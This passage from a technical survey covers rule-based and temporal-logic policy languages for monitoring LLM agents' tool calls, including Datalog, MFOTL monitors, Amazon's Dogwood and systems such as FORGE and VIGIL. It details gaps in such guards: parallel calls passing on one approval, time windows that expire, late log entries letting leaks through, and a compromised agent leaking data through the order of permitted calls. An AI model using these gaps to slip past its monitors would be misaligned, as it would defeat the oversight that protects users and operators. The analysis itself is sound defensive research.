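symbol_y(T2, X) :- next_step(T, T2), state_s(T), head(T, X), symbol_x(T, X).
```

Here `T`, `T2` and `X` each stand for a group of digits. Further rules copy every cell that is not under the head from one step to the next, and a last rule accepts the input if the machine ends in its accepting state. Charalambidis and colleagues give every position of the input exactly one letter, so rules can tell that a letter is absent by finding a different one there, as with `other` above. In a general database, a missing row doesn't imply that another row is present, so the rules must be able to negate input relations.

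The theorem guarantees only that suitable rules exist. Nobody could audit a policy that simulates a Turing machine, so in practice the theorem is useful mainly for showing what the rules cannot express. Suppose a coordinating agent has to distribute documents among three sub-agents, and a company forbids any sub-agent to hold two documents from clients in conflict. A rule that blocks the job when no permitted distribution exists must solve graph three-colouring. Stratified Datalog can express that rule if and only if P = NP, which is an open question. Answer set programming, the language behind ToolGuardian, can describe the problem directly. Higher-order Datalog, whose rules accept relations as arguments, can also express it, and Charalambidis and colleagues prove that its second-order form can express everything computable in exponential time.

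### An order for the data values

A trace orders its events, but the theorem needs an order on every value in the database, including addresses and file names. For values in the trace, the order of first appearance will do. Let `occurs(V, P)` hold if value `V` appears in the event at `P`:

```
repeat(V, P) :- occurs(V, P), occurs(V, Q), Q < P.
debut(V, P) :- occurs(V, P), not repeat(V, P).
older(V, W) :- debut(V, P), debut(W, Q), P < Q.
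```

In the example run, vendor.txt comes before salaries.csv, which comes before Dana's address. Event 8 introduces Pat's address and the subject line "Salaries" together, so the rules must break the tie, for instance by sorting the argument names alphabetically. Two new addresses in the same `to` list would still be tied if the converter had dropped their positions in the list.

Values that occur only in domain facts, such as colleagues whom the run never mentions, have no place in this order, but Datalog engines can supply an order for them. Soufflé's *Introduction to Datalog* describes a function, `ord`, that returns the internal number of a piece of text. The tutorial uses it to build a successor relation and to find the first and last elements, with negation at each step. These numbers are specific to one program and have no meaning of their own, so a policy's verdict should not depend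 on which value comes first.

### Concurrent events

FORGE's event graph leaves some events unordered, so the theorem does not apply. Suppose a coordinating agent sends a single message to n sub-agents and each of them toggles the mail filter once. No edge joins one toggle to another, so swapping any two leaves the graph unchanged. If the rules do not mention sub-agents by name, the swap also leaves every relation they derive unchanged. Among the toggles, a two-column relation can therefore hold only for all pairs of different toggles, for each toggle paired with itself, for both, or for neither.

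The number of such patterns does not grow with n. Once there are at least as many toggles as any rule has variables, one more toggle gives the rules no new way to match. Each round then derives the same patterns for n toggles as for n + 1, so the final answer is the same for both, although one number is even and the other odd. Neither recursion nor stratified negation helps, because the rules have no way to pick a toggle to count first.

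The same happens with other unordered data. *On Polynomial Time Computation Over Unordered Structures* notes that logic with recursive definitions does not express all polynomial-time properties of such data. According to *Fixed-Point Definability and Polynomial Time on Chordal Graphs and Line Graphs*, it was still an open question in 2010 whether any logic does.

Rules lose the ability to compute parity only when the number of unordered toggles is unlimited. With a fixed number of agents, the rules can follow each agent's own sequence, which FORGE orders, and combine the results. An engine with built-in counting, such as Soufflé, can also count the toggles without ordering them.

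Another remedy is to fall back on the order of the merged log. This is safe for toggles, because any order gives the same total, but it can give the wrong answer for other events. If one agent scans the code while another edits it, the log may place the scan after the edit even though the scan never read the new version. A rule based on log order would accept that scan, but FORGE's `covered` rule would not.

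### Arithmetic and text

Pure Datalog treats values as opaque. Consistently renaming the database values that the rules do not mention changes the answers only by the same renaming. The rules therefore cannot test whether an address ends in `@corp.example` unless a table lists the company's addresses. They also cannot add two amounts, since the sum may be a number that the database does not contain.

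Engines remove these limits by adding functions on text and numbers. With arithmetic, the `spare` relation can hold an ordinary number instead of a position, and a rule can test whether the number of toggles is even.

Evaluation is also no longer guaranteed to finish when rules can create new values. The Soufflé tutorial gives the fact `A(0)` and the rule `A(i + 1) :- A(i)`, which together generate numbers forever. Soufflé's developers write in *Programming with High-Level Abstractions* (2024) that they gave up guaranteed termination when they added numbers, records and strings, which they needed for analysing software.

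This affects FORGE, which uses Soufflé. Palumbo and colleagues write that evaluation ends on every finite database, which is true of Datalog with stratified negation alone. It may fail if a recursive rule creates new values. Suppose a policy needs to know how many levels of management separate two employees:

```
above(E, M, 1) :- manager(E, M).
above(E, N, D + 1) :- above(E, M, D), manager(M, N).
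```

If a data-entry error makes two people each other's manager, `D` grows without end, and the guard never returns a result for the agent's proposed action. Without the third column, evaluation would stop because there are only finitely many pairs of employees. A condition such as `D < 20` also makes it stop. Counters that follow the trace, like the one for spare approvals, can't run forever because each step uses up an event.

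Text functions can also keep a recursive rule from terminating, for example when the rule adds a character at each step. A rule that repeatedly decodes a web address to find data hidden under several layers of encoding will terminate if every step shortens the text or leaves it unchanged.

Some forms of arithmetic keep evaluation finite. Limit Datalog allows integers but keeps only an upper or lower bound in each numeric column. *Complexity of Arithmetic in Warded Datalog+-* proves that Limit Datalog expresses exactly the class coNP, the yes-or-no questions for which a "no" has a short proof. The rule about conflicting clients is in this class. A "no" means that the job need not be blocked, and a permitted distribution of the documents proves it.

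### Properties that one trace does not determine

A query gives the same answer for two runs with identical facts, however powerful the language. If the two runs should get different verdicts, no set of rules can be correct for both.

Runs with the same trace can differ in what the user intended. Suppose the company employs two people named Dana, and the user asks the agent to send a summary to Dana without naming a department. The agent picks one, and the trace is the same whichever Dana the user meant. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that generally no policy admits only appropriate runs, even in an expressive language. Their example is whether an email faithfully summarises a document. Sapien can ask a language model that question, but the answer can only narrow what the rest of the policy allows. Sapien does not try to detect when a user asks to delete the wrong file.

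Rules over a single trace also cannot compare runs. Suppose two assistants each read the salary table and then email a customer that the office opens at nine. The first always sends that message. The second, controlled by an attacker, sends it only if the salaries total more than a million, and otherwise writes that the office opens at ten. Only the second assistant's email reveals something about the salaries, yet the two traces can be identical. Detecting the leak requires comparing the run with what the same assistant would have done with a different salary table. Checking non-interference requires this kind of comparison.

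A recursive taint rule avoids the question by refusing both emails. Sapien's policies would allow any message permitted for the task, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised agent could still leak information through the order of permitted calls. An offline query over an archive of many runs can find, for example, customers who made the same request and received different refunds, but it can compare only runs that took place.

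Unrecorded facts, such as an approval by telephone, are a simpler case because rules can use them once someone adds them to the database.

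## Temporal logic and rule-based monitors

Runtime verification checks the events of a running program against a specification. Engineers add code that reports events such as method calls, and a separate program, the monitor, reads them in order and raises an alarm when they violate the specification. This covers only the current run, but it works on programs that are too large or opaque to analyse in advance, as language models are. Researchers tried most of the designs that agent guardrails now use years before language-model agents existed. The designs differ mainly in what the monitor stores between events.

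### Program traces as tables

Two systems from 2005 ran queries over the traces of Java programs. Goldsmith, O'Callahan and Aiken, in *Relational Queries over Program Traces*, stored method invocations in one table and object allocations in another. An invocation's row holds the method, its arguments and result, and the times at which the call began and ended. Their language, PTQL, resembles SQL, the standard database language. In that style, a query for an email after a sensitive read joins the table to itself:

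```
SELECT r.startTime, s.startTime
FROM MethodInvocation r JOIN MethodInvocation s
     ON r.endTime < s.startTime
WHERE r.name = 'readFile' AND r.arg = 'salaries.csv'
  AND s.name = 'sendEmail'
```

This is the `leak` rule in different notation. Since one row covers the whole call, comparing the read's end with the email's start excludes a read that was still in progress when the email call began. The PTQL compiler adds code to the Java program so that the query runs alongside it. The team found performance bugs this way in the Tomcat web server and in IBM's Java class library.

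Martin, Livshits and Lam presented PQL in *Finding Application Errors and Security Flaws Using PQL* (2005). A PQL query looks like the shortest piece of Java that would commit the error it searches for. A query can call itself, so it can follow a string from a web request through any number of concatenations into a database command, just as `tainted` follows a chain of events. They reported 206 errors in six large open-source applications. PQL's taint tracking can be precise because every concatenation is a method call that the monitor observes. An agent's model copies and rewrites text internally, so FORGE has to treat everything in the context as a possible influence.

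### Rules with a memory

Other monitors keep a small memory that each event changes. Eagle, from *Rule-Based Runtime Verification* (Barringer, Goldberg, Havelund and Sen, 2004), lets users define temporal operators as equations that refer to the next step:

```
Always(F)     = F and next Always(F)
Eventually(F) = F or next Eventually(F)
```

After each event, the monitor evaluates the part of the formula about the present and keeps the rest to check later. At the end of the run, any remaining `Always` counts as true and any remaining `Eventually` as false. The remaining formulas could become large and slow to process, so Barringer, Rydeheard and Havelund designed a simpler successor, RuleR. Its rules specify what must hold at the next event, and an author marks each rule as lasting for one step, until it fires, or for the whole run.

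In LogFire, which Havelund described in *Rule-Based Runtime Verification Revisited* (2015), a fact stays in memory until a rule removes it. The office assistant's approvals could then look like this:

```
approval(a)               -> add Approved(a)
email(a), Approved(a)     -> remove Approved(a)
email(a), not Approved(a) -> report a
```

After event 7 of the example run, the memory holds `Approved(dana@corp.example)`. Event 8 is an email to Pat, so the third rule reports it. An email to Dana would have passed and used up her approval. Datalog needs more rules to make an approval single-use because its facts never disappear. But removing facts makes the order of execution matter. If the engine applied the second rule before testing the third, it would delete Dana's approval and then report the email to her as unapproved, so an engine has to test every condition before it changes the memory.

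The rule language nfer derives intervals instead of facts about single moments. Kauffman, Havelund and Joshi introduced it in 2016 and applied it to telemetry from the Curiosity Mars rover. A rule such as `exposure :- read before email` creates an interval from the read to the email, and further rules can combine it with other intervals. Kauffman and Zimmermann proved in *The Complexity of Evaluating Nfer* (2022) that no algorithm can evaluate the full language. The proof needs both recursion and unlimited data values, which together also let a Soufflé program count forever. Without data, evaluation takes polynomial time.

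### Once and since

Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) extends the logic of `since` and `until` with data values and time limits. Its traces are sequences of small databases, each with a timestamp. Two operators cover most rules about the past:

```
A since[I] B   holds at position i if, for some j <= i,
               B holds at j,
               the time from j to i lies in the interval I,
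               and A holds at every k with j < k <= i

once[I] B      means  true since[I] B
```

Without an interval, any amount of time will do. In MFOTL, the violation query for unapproved emails is a single line, shown here above the Datalog version:

```
send_email(a) and not once approval(a)

cleared(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), approval(A, P), P < S.
unapproved(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), not cleared(S, A).
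```

The formula doesn't mention positions because `once` looks back from the current event. The variable `a` still ties the approval to the recipient. The output in event 7 is only "approved", so that event also has to be linked to Dana's address. MFOTL can express this link as `output(c, "approved") and once request_approval(c, a)`, where `c` is the call identifier.

A monitor can evaluate the query without rereading the trace. It keeps the set of addresses for which `once approval(a)` holds, which is empty through event 6 and contains Dana's address from event 7. At event 8 it subtracts this set from the email's recipients and reports the remainder, Pat's address. For `A since B`, the monitor needs only the previous result, because the formula holds now if B holds now, or if A holds now and the formula held one event ago. If the formula has a time limit, the monitor must also keep the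 timestamps of the matching B events.

MonPoly, developed at ETH Zurich and one of the engines in the replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, works roughly like this, storing the answer to each part of a formula as a finite table. It therefore rejects `not once approval(a)` on its own, because the answer would be every possible address except Dana's. Combining that formula with `send_email(a)` makes the answer finite. The same restriction forced the Datalog version to compute `cleared` before negating it.

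DejaVu, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus introduced in 2017, avoids the restriction by numbering data values as they appear and encoding sets of these numbers as binary decision diagrams, which are compressed graphs of yes-or-no choices. It reserves one number for all values not yet seen, so "everyone except Dana" is as easy to store as "Dana".

Optimised monitors like these are complicated enough to contain bugs. Schneider, Basin, Krstić and Traytel therefore wrote VeriMon, an MFOTL monitor with a correctness proof checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. In *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2019), they compared VeriMon's output with that of two unverified monitors and found discrepancies.

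All three tools were built to detect violations. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies programs that also prevent them, by suppressing or causing actions. For example, a guard suppresses an action when it holds an agent's email. To enforce a rule that every complaint must get a reply within a day, a guard would need to be able to send the reply.

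### What recursion added

MFOTL has no recursive definitions, so it cannot define `tainted` for chains of unlimited length. Havelund and Peled closed this gap for DejaVu in *An Extension of LTL with Rules and Its Application to Runtime Verification* (2019). One of their examples concerns processes that start other processes, where each may report data only to a process that started it, directly or through others:

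```
spawned(x, y) := previous spawned(x, y)
              or spawn(x, y)
              or exists z (previous spawned(x, z) and spawn(z, y))
```

The first line carries old facts forward, the second adds a direct start, and the third extends a chain. For agents, the rule would stop a sub-agent from reporting to anyone but the agents above it, at any depth of delegation. Rules of this kind can also track whether the number of mail-filter toggles so far is even or odd, which plain temporal logic cannot do.

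Zingg and colleagues added a similar construct to MFOTL and VeriMon in *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules* (2022), and extended the machine-checked proof to cover it. MFOTL has operators that refer to the near future, so the monitor may have to wait for later events before it can evaluate a recursive definition, and the proof had to account for that.

Both versions require a recursive definition to refer to its own values only at strictly earlier moments. This doesn't limit taint tracking, because an event can depend only on earlier ones, and it means the monitor never has to repeat rounds of evaluation until nothing changes. However, it rules out recursion within a single moment. For example, suppose folders inherit access from their parents and the company's current folder tree is one database. Finding every folder that HR can open then requires following the tree to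 any depth without moving back in time. Datalog does this with the two lines of code in the Paris metro example.

### Amazon's Dogwood

Dogwood, which Amazon released as open source in August 2026, adds temporal conditions to Cedar, the company's authorization language. A Cedar rule permits or forbids a principal (a user or agent) to perform an action on a resource. Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule and no `forbid` rule matches it, as in FORGE's default. Cedar evaluates only the current request, but a Dogwood rule can use a `when temporal` block to examine earlier tool calls in the session.

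According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's core is a subset of MFOTL, and its operators for common cases are macros over that core. `formerly within 1h` is MFOTL's `once` with a window, and other macros count and add up events. The interpreter evaluates each temporal condition on the event history and puts the result in a field of the request, and Cedar then makes the decision. An Invariant application can similarly supply a list of approved recipients, but in Dogwood the logic that computes the supplied fact is part of the policy.

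One of AWS's examples makes an approval valid for a single use. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the latest balance lookup, which stands in for an approval. Neither event is tied to an account, so a lookup for one customer would license a transfer to anybody. The version below adapts the rule to the office assistant and adds the recipient:

```
permit (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_email",
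        resource)
when temporal {
  !AgentCore::Action::"Office___send_email"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.to: context.input.to }
  since within 1h
  AgentCore::Action::"Office___request_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.recipient: context.input.to,
      output.approved: true }
};
```

`context.input.to` is the recipient of the proposed email. The condition has the form `(not sent) since approved`, with both events restricted to that recipient. As with the balance lookup, a separate `permit` must allow the approval request itself.

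| Time | Event | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Approval for Dana completes | |
| 9:05 | Agent proposes an email to Dana | Allow: approved five minutes ago, nothing sent since |
| 9:06 | Email tool reports success | |
| 9:10 | Agent proposes another email to Dana | Deny: an email has gone out since the approval |
| 9:20 | New approval for Dana completes | |
| 10:30 | Agent proposes an email to Dana | Deny: the approval is 70 minutes old |
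| 10:31 | Agent proposes an email to Pat | Deny: no approval names Pat |

The rule has a gap when calls run in parallel. If the agent proposes two emails to Dana at 9:05, neither has a response yet, so the condition holds for both and both are sent on one approval. Matching the request instead of the response would make every email block itself, because the history includes the request under review. MFOTL's `previous` operator would help, because `previous ((not requested) since approved)` tests the history up to the event before the current one, but the operators AWS lists for its hosted service, AgentCore, include no equivalent. AWS's advice to wait for an earlier response does not help, because both emails come after the approval. A second policy that caps requests at one per minute would narrow the gap.

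The rule also limits each approval less exactly than its name suggests. Suppose Dana's manager approves two emails in a row and the agent then sends the first. The rule denies the second email because one has been sent since the latest approval. The recursive `spare` counter would allow it because it tracks how many approvals remain, while `since` tracks only whether any remain. And if the email tool sends the message but reports an error, the approval remains valid and the agent can send the email again.

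AgentCore limits a policy to three temporal operators and a policy engine to 25 temporal policies. No window can exceed 24 hours, so a policy cannot express an approval that is valid for a week. Before enforcing a policy, an operator can run it in a mode that only logs its decisions.

### The analysis that temporal conditions give up

Because a Cedar decision depends on one request, a program can reason about all possible requests at once. According to AWS, its Cedar Analysis toolkit can determine, for example, whether two policies are equivalent, whether a change grants unintended permissions, and whether a new rule would accidentally deny everything. Tests on sample requests can't settle such questions. The toolkit can't analyze policy sets that use temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that Amazon's team gives this limitation as the reason for making Dogwood a separate language instead of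 extending Cedar. Existing Cedar policies are valid in Dogwood without changes.

No analyser for unrestricted MFOTL can be complete. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order formula, whether some finite database satisfies it, and comparing two policies would require deciding this. Shmueli also proved in 1987 that no algorithm can decide whether two recursive Datalog programs always give the same answers. The checks for redundant or contradictory rules that FORGE's developers describe can therefore work for many policies but not for all. Dogwood uses only part of MFOTL, so a restricted form of it might still be analysable.

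The trade-off also matters to NVIDIA, which chose Cedar for its agent sandbox partly because programs can compare Cedar policies and partly because the language offers "a path to temporal policies" (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). Cedar's analysis tools cannot currently analyze temporal policies.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) keeps static analysis possible by giving up data values. It translates simple temporal policies into finite automata and checks them against an agent's workflow graph, which lists the steps the application can take and the transitions between them. The check searches every combination of a workflow step and an automaton state, so it covers every path before the agent runs. It took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 steps. More than half of the 18 sample workflows, which the team built itself, could reach a sensitive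 step without human review. The method needs an application that fixes its transitions in advance. In the office assistant, the model can call any tool after any other, so for almost any ordering rule, the graph would contain a path that breaks it.

Amazon's reference interpreter for Dogwood is meant for exploring and testing the language, not for production use, and its evaluation time can grow with the length of the event log. InfoQ also reports that a deployment must supply trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, stable tool and field names, durable storage, and separation between customers' histories. FORGE and VIGIL assume the same conditions for a faithful trace. AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, a set of agent sandboxes that uses Dogwood. Dogwood's roadmap at release included rules about what must eventually happen and policies for handing work between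 agents.

### Other temporal languages for agents

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, whose rules have the form `before(call, condition, earlier call, condition)` and can query the current state of the tools as well as the history. Agent-C translates the rules into constraints for an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold. It runs the check while the model is writing a call, so the model can back up and write another. On τ-bench, all calls complied with the policies, as they should by design with a gate of this kind. More informatively, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed more tasks with the gate, 75.2% against 71.8% without it.

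*AgentLTL* uses one set of temporal formulas to score finished runs, block calls and supply a training reward. Blocking a call with a warning, but allowing it if the model repeated it, improved compliance in five of seven models. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four models, because they had no chance to recover.

*VIGIL* also uses an SMT solver. In its main example, an agent builds masks of moving objects from a car's camera footage, and every intermediate file that requires validation must pass it before another step uses the file:

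```
always (needs_validation(x) and consume(x)
        implies once valid(x))
```

This is the approval rule with a file in place of an address, and it has the same weakness. If the agent changes the file after validation but keeps its name, `once valid(x)` still holds. `(not write(x)) since valid(x)` would catch the change. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its reports were correct. The paper groups PCAS, the earlier version of FORGE, with monitors that check single calls without memory. That description does not fit FORGE's rules, which follow influence through the whole event graph.

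Sapien, whose policies store values from earlier tool results, uses regular expressions where the other systems use temporal operators. Regular expressions suit tasks with several independent parts, because the language of Tiffany and colleagues has an operator that interleaves two sequences while preserving the order within each. For example, `(read_inbox . send_email) || (search_web . post_msg)` allows any mixture of the two tasks but never allows an email to be sent before the inbox is read.

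### Operators or rules

Temporal operators are clearer when a policy concerns freshness. In the Datalog version of the rule about edits since the last scan, an author could easily reverse one of the comparisons, but `since` needs no comparisons. Time windows are also shorter to write, because `once[0,24h]` replaces a table of times and a subtraction. A past-time operator determines what history the monitor has to keep, while a Datalog engine may have to work that out from the comparisons between positions.

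The advantage disappears when a query is about which events influenced others rather than when they occurred. Temporal logic can represent the edges of an event graph as facts, but following them to arbitrary depth requires recursive definitions, which MonPoly's original language and Dogwood's documented operators lack. Datalog also lets an author define a relation once and reuse it in many rules, such as a `recipient` relation that combines the to, cc and bcc fields.

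Some policies do not fit temporal operators at all once events carry data. Kamp's theorem equates temporal and first-order logic only for traces of plain letters. Abiteboul, Herr and Van den Bussche proved in *Temporal Versus First-Order Logic to Query Temporal Databases* (1996) that temporal logic becomes strictly weaker when each moment holds a whole table. It cannot express that the table was identical at two different moments. Suppose an agent that tidies a shared folder must, before it finishes, return the folder to some state that an earlier listing recorded. With positions, this takes three short rules:

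```
differ(P, Q) :- listed(P, F), listing(Q), not listed(Q, F).
differ(P, Q) :- listing(P), listed(Q, F), not listed(P, F).
restored(Q) :- listing(P), listing(Q), P < Q, not differ(P, Q).
```

`listing(P)` holds when the event at position `P` lists the folder, and `listed(P, F)` holds for each file `F` it shows. The rules can refer to two positions at once and compare everything found at each. A temporal formula can carry individual file names back to an earlier position, but not the complete list.

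A single policy can combine Datalog-style rules with temporal operators. Mangle, an open-source language that extends Datalog, allows temporal operators inside rule bodies. Mangle's *Temporal Reasoning* gives the rule `reliably_active(X) :- [-[0d, 30d] active(X).` for something that has been active continuously for 30 days. Here, ordinary rules could derive who approved what and which events are tainted, and a temporal operator could express how recent the approval must be.

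## Negation while a run is unfinished

Past-time operators such as `once` and `since` refer only to events that have already happened. Datalog has no such restriction, so a query can apply `not` to events that have yet to occur. Under negation as failure, an event that has not been recorded yet counts as false, and a later event can overturn the verdict.

### Stable and unstable verdicts

Suppose the application had let event 8 of the office assistant's run go through, and that the company also requires the agent to check that each email arrived, using a tool called `confirm_delivery`. The rules mirror the ones for approvals:

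```
confirmed(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), call(Q, confirm_delivery),
                   argument(Q, "recipient", A), S < Q.
unconfirmed(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), not confirmed(S, A).
```

At position 8, this query and the approval query both report the email to Pat. The agent then requests approval for Pat at position 9, receives it at 10 and confirms delivery at 11.

| Trace up to position | `unapproved` | `unconfirmed` |
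|---|---|---|
| 8 | Email 8 to Pat | Email 8 to Pat |
| 10 | Email 8 to Pat | Email 8 to Pat |
| 11 | Email 8 to Pat | Nothing |

The late approval changes nothing, because `cleared` requires `P < S` and 10 is not less than 8. The confirmation counts, so the engine no longer derives the other violation.

A verdict is stable if the violation it reports still holds in every continuation of the trace. The verdict `unapproved(8, "pat@outside.example")` is stable because new events get positions from 9 upwards, so they can't supply the missing approval before 8. The same argument applies to any rule whose negated relations use only events earlier than the one being judged.

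A stratified query's verdict can still change as a run continues. Both queries above are stratified, so each has exactly one result on a fixed set of facts. But the events up to position 8 and the events up to position 11 are different sets, so the correct result can differ between them.

Rules written for live checks often leave out the comparison that makes them stable. The rules given earlier for FORGE's policy on publishing code deny a push if some edit has no later scan, and they set no limit on when the scan may happen. In a live check this is harmless, because nothing comes after the candidate push. An auditor who runs the same rules over a finished log can get wrong answers in both directions. With an edit at position 4, a push at 5 and a scan at 6, the late scan covers the edit and the push looks legitimate. With an edit at 2, a scan at 3, a push at 4 and another edit at 5, the last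 edit turns a properly scanned push into a violation. Tying both the scan and the edit to the push removes these errors:

```
covered(E, A) :- edit(E), push(A), scan_passed(S), depends(S, E), S < A.
deny(A) :- push(A), edit(E), E < A, not covered(E, A).
```

A change in domain facts can also reverse a verdict. The `leak` rule contains `not staff(A)`, so if the company hires Pat next week, later audits will miss the leak. To prevent this, the staff list must include dates, or the guard must store a copy of the list with each run.

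### Rules about later events

Some policies do concern the future, and for these the rules need something that closes the period in which the missing event could still occur. One way is a deadline. The following version allows three events for the confirmation:

```
closed(S) :- call(S, send_email), event(Q, _, _), Q >= S + 3.
on_time(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), call(Q, confirm_delivery),
                 argument(Q, "recipient", A), S < Q, Q <= S + 3.
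missed(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), closed(S), not on_time(S, A).
```

For the email at position 8, the engine can derive `missed` only once event 11 is in the trace. By then every position where a confirmation would count is filled, so later events can't change the result.

If the run stops at position 10, however, `closed(8)` never holds and the rule never fires. An end-of-run event and a second rule that derives `closed(S)` from it solve this. The application has to write that event, because an agent's last message looks like any other. It also has to start a new trace if the user reopens the conversation later, or new events could change the verdict. A deadline in minutes needs a timer that writes events, since a run that has stopped produces none.

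Xavier and colleagues build deadlines into their policy language for workflow graphs. One form requires a second event to follow a first within a set number of steps. For example, an agent that fetches personal data must anonymise it within three steps. Another form requires the second event to happen before the first happens again. Five of their 15 sample policies take this form, including "Deploy approval", which requires an approval after each deployment and before the next. A run that deploys once without approval and then ends does not break this policy. A rule that no deployment may happen without an earlier approval would catch the first deployment before it ran.

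### A third verdict

Where neither a deadline nor an end marker is available, a monitor can report that it does not know yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, give LTL formulas three possible verdicts on an unfinished trace:

- true, if every continuation satisfies the formula;
- false, if no continuation does;
- inconclusive otherwise.

A simplified policy, without the join on recipients, requires an approval before the first email. After a request and a file read, the verdict is inconclusive. The policy becomes permanently true if an approval comes next and permanently false if an email comes next. With only two truth values, a monitor would have to classify the run as compliant or noncompliant before either event had occurred.

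The construction builds one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and marks every state from which some continuation would still be accepted. After each event, the monitor checks whether each automaton can still be in a marked state. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton cannot, and true if the negation's automaton cannot. Combining the two automata gives a single machine that reports each verdict at the earliest event that settles it.

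Bauer and colleagues call a trace a bad prefix if it already guarantees a violation and a good prefix if it already guarantees compliance, terms they take from Kupferman and Vardi. They add the ugly prefix, which no finite continuation can turn into a good or bad one. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. "Every email is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not monitorable, because after any trace a confirmation could still come, and so could another email. Every trace is therefore an ugly prefix.

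A rule can be monitorable and still never get a verdict on some runs. In a rule adapted from one of their examples, the agent must either only read, or only read and write drafts until the user signs off. An agent that drafts forever without a sign-off breaks the rule, but the verdict stays inconclusive because the sign-off could still come. The rule is monitorable because, at any point in such a run, a sign-off would make it true and any action other than reading or drafting, such as sending an email, would make it false.

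Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, use a stricter definition, which requires a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every success. The drafting rule fails it. They also give a simple test for formulas with time limits. Write the formula with `until`, `and` and `not`, and ignore every `until` that has a time limit. If each remaining `until` lies under an odd number of negations, a monitor can detect every violation. If each lies under an even number, a monitor can detect every success. The rule that every request must eventually get a grant becomes:

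```
not (true until (request and not (true until grant)))
```

The outer `until` is under one negation and the inner one is under two, so the formula fails both halves of the test. If the grant must come within five time units, only the outer `until` remains, and a monitor can then detect every violation.

In Datalog, the third verdict can be a relation of its own:

```
pending(S, A) :- recipient(S, A), not confirmed(S, A), not closed(S).
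```

Rows in `pending` come and go as events arrive, so they suit a to-do list better than an alarm. Combining the verdicts on a rule's parts does not always give the verdict on the whole rule. At position 8, "the agent eventually confirms" and "the agent never confirms" are both inconclusive, but joining them with "or" gives a statement that is already true, because one of them must hold. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) shows that the three verdicts can still be defined part by part if each part of the formula stands for sets of traces instead of a single verdict.

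Rules that refer only to past events need no third verdict. LEANGUARD's policy language has `previous`, `once` and `since`, and Sankar and colleagues define their meaning by reading the history backwards, newest event first. In that direction, `once` becomes "eventually" and `since` becomes `until`. The sequence ends at the start of the run and already exists in full, so every formula is true or false. If evaluation fails with an error, the guard refuses the call. Dogwood also looks only at past events, but *Tether* (2026) points out that its window is bounded. Once an event drops out of the window, it is treated as absent. A rule that forbids outside email for 24 hours after the agent reads a salary table therefore stops applying in the 25th hour, even if the table is still in the agent's context.

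### What a guard can enforce

Detecting a violation is less demanding than preventing one. In 2000 Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, characterised the policies that a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and stop it. He showed that such a policy must meet three conditions:

1. It judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. If it rejects an unfinished run, it rejects every continuation of that run.
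3. If it rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of it.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. The second condition requires stable verdicts because a program may stop at any time, so a monitor cannot allow a forbidden state in the hope that a later event will correct it. To guarantee that every email is followed by a confirmation, the monitor would have to forbid email altogether, because the agent might stop right after sending one.

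One of Schneider's automata forbids sending any message after reading a file, which is the `leak` rule without its joins. Another allows a seller who has taken a customer's payment no action except delivering the service, but it cannot force the delivery, since the seller can stop. The office assistant's guard can treat confirmations the same way, by refusing every call except `confirm_delivery` while any sent email is unconfirmed. This check uses only earlier positions, so its verdicts are stable. It is stricter than the original policy because it forbids an agent to send two emails and then confirm both.

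A monitor that can only stop the agent can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. "No customer waits more than ten minutes for a reply" is a safety property, because after ten minutes the violation is final. Stopping the agent does not prevent the violation, since the clock keeps running. Schneider notes that a limit on execution steps can be enforced this way, because stopping the program also stops the steps. This reasoning does not apply to a guard that refuses a call and lets the agent try again. If refusals take up positions in the trace, an agent can exceed a limit of three events even when the guard refuses every call it proposes.

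History-based access control is enforceable in principle, as Basin et al. (2012) note in their refinement of Schneider's result, so rules about earlier approvals and reads are too. In practice, the guard must also have the history when it decides.

### Facts that arrive late

The argument for stable verdicts assumed that the past is closed, meaning that nobody adds an event at position 7 after the guard has judged position 8. Real logs break this assumption in several ways. Parallel calls finish out of order, a tool's output may reach the model before it reaches the log, and several agents may write to one log over different connections. The result depends on the rule:

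| Fact that arrives late | Rule | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| The approval for Dana | An email needs an earlier approval | Refuses a permitted email |
| The output with the salary table | No outside email after a sensitive read | Allows the leak |
| The response to an earlier email | One email per approval | Allows a second email |

A wrongly refused email can be retried, but the two wrongly allowed ones have already been sent when the fact arrives, and withdrawing the verdict does not undo that. The same kind of gap lets the three parallel transfers in InfoQ's example pass a $5,000 cap, because the cap adds up only the responses received so far.

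FORGE makes the guard wait until it has seen every event that may have influenced the action. Its wrappers register each event before the wrapped function returns, and every update to the event graph carries the next number in a sequence. The policy engine runs several workers, each with its own copy of the graph. A request for a verdict includes the sequence number by which all the events that may have influenced the action are in the log, and the worker answers only after its copy has reached that number. With 32 agents running at once on airline tasks from τ²-bench, Palumbo and colleagues measured a median decision time of 0.19 milliseconds at the server, including synchronization. Waiting in this way is enough for checking taint and approvals that the agent has received, but not for enforcing a spending limit shared by several agents, because the worker's copy may lack a transfer that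 another agent has just proposed if that transfer did not influence this one.

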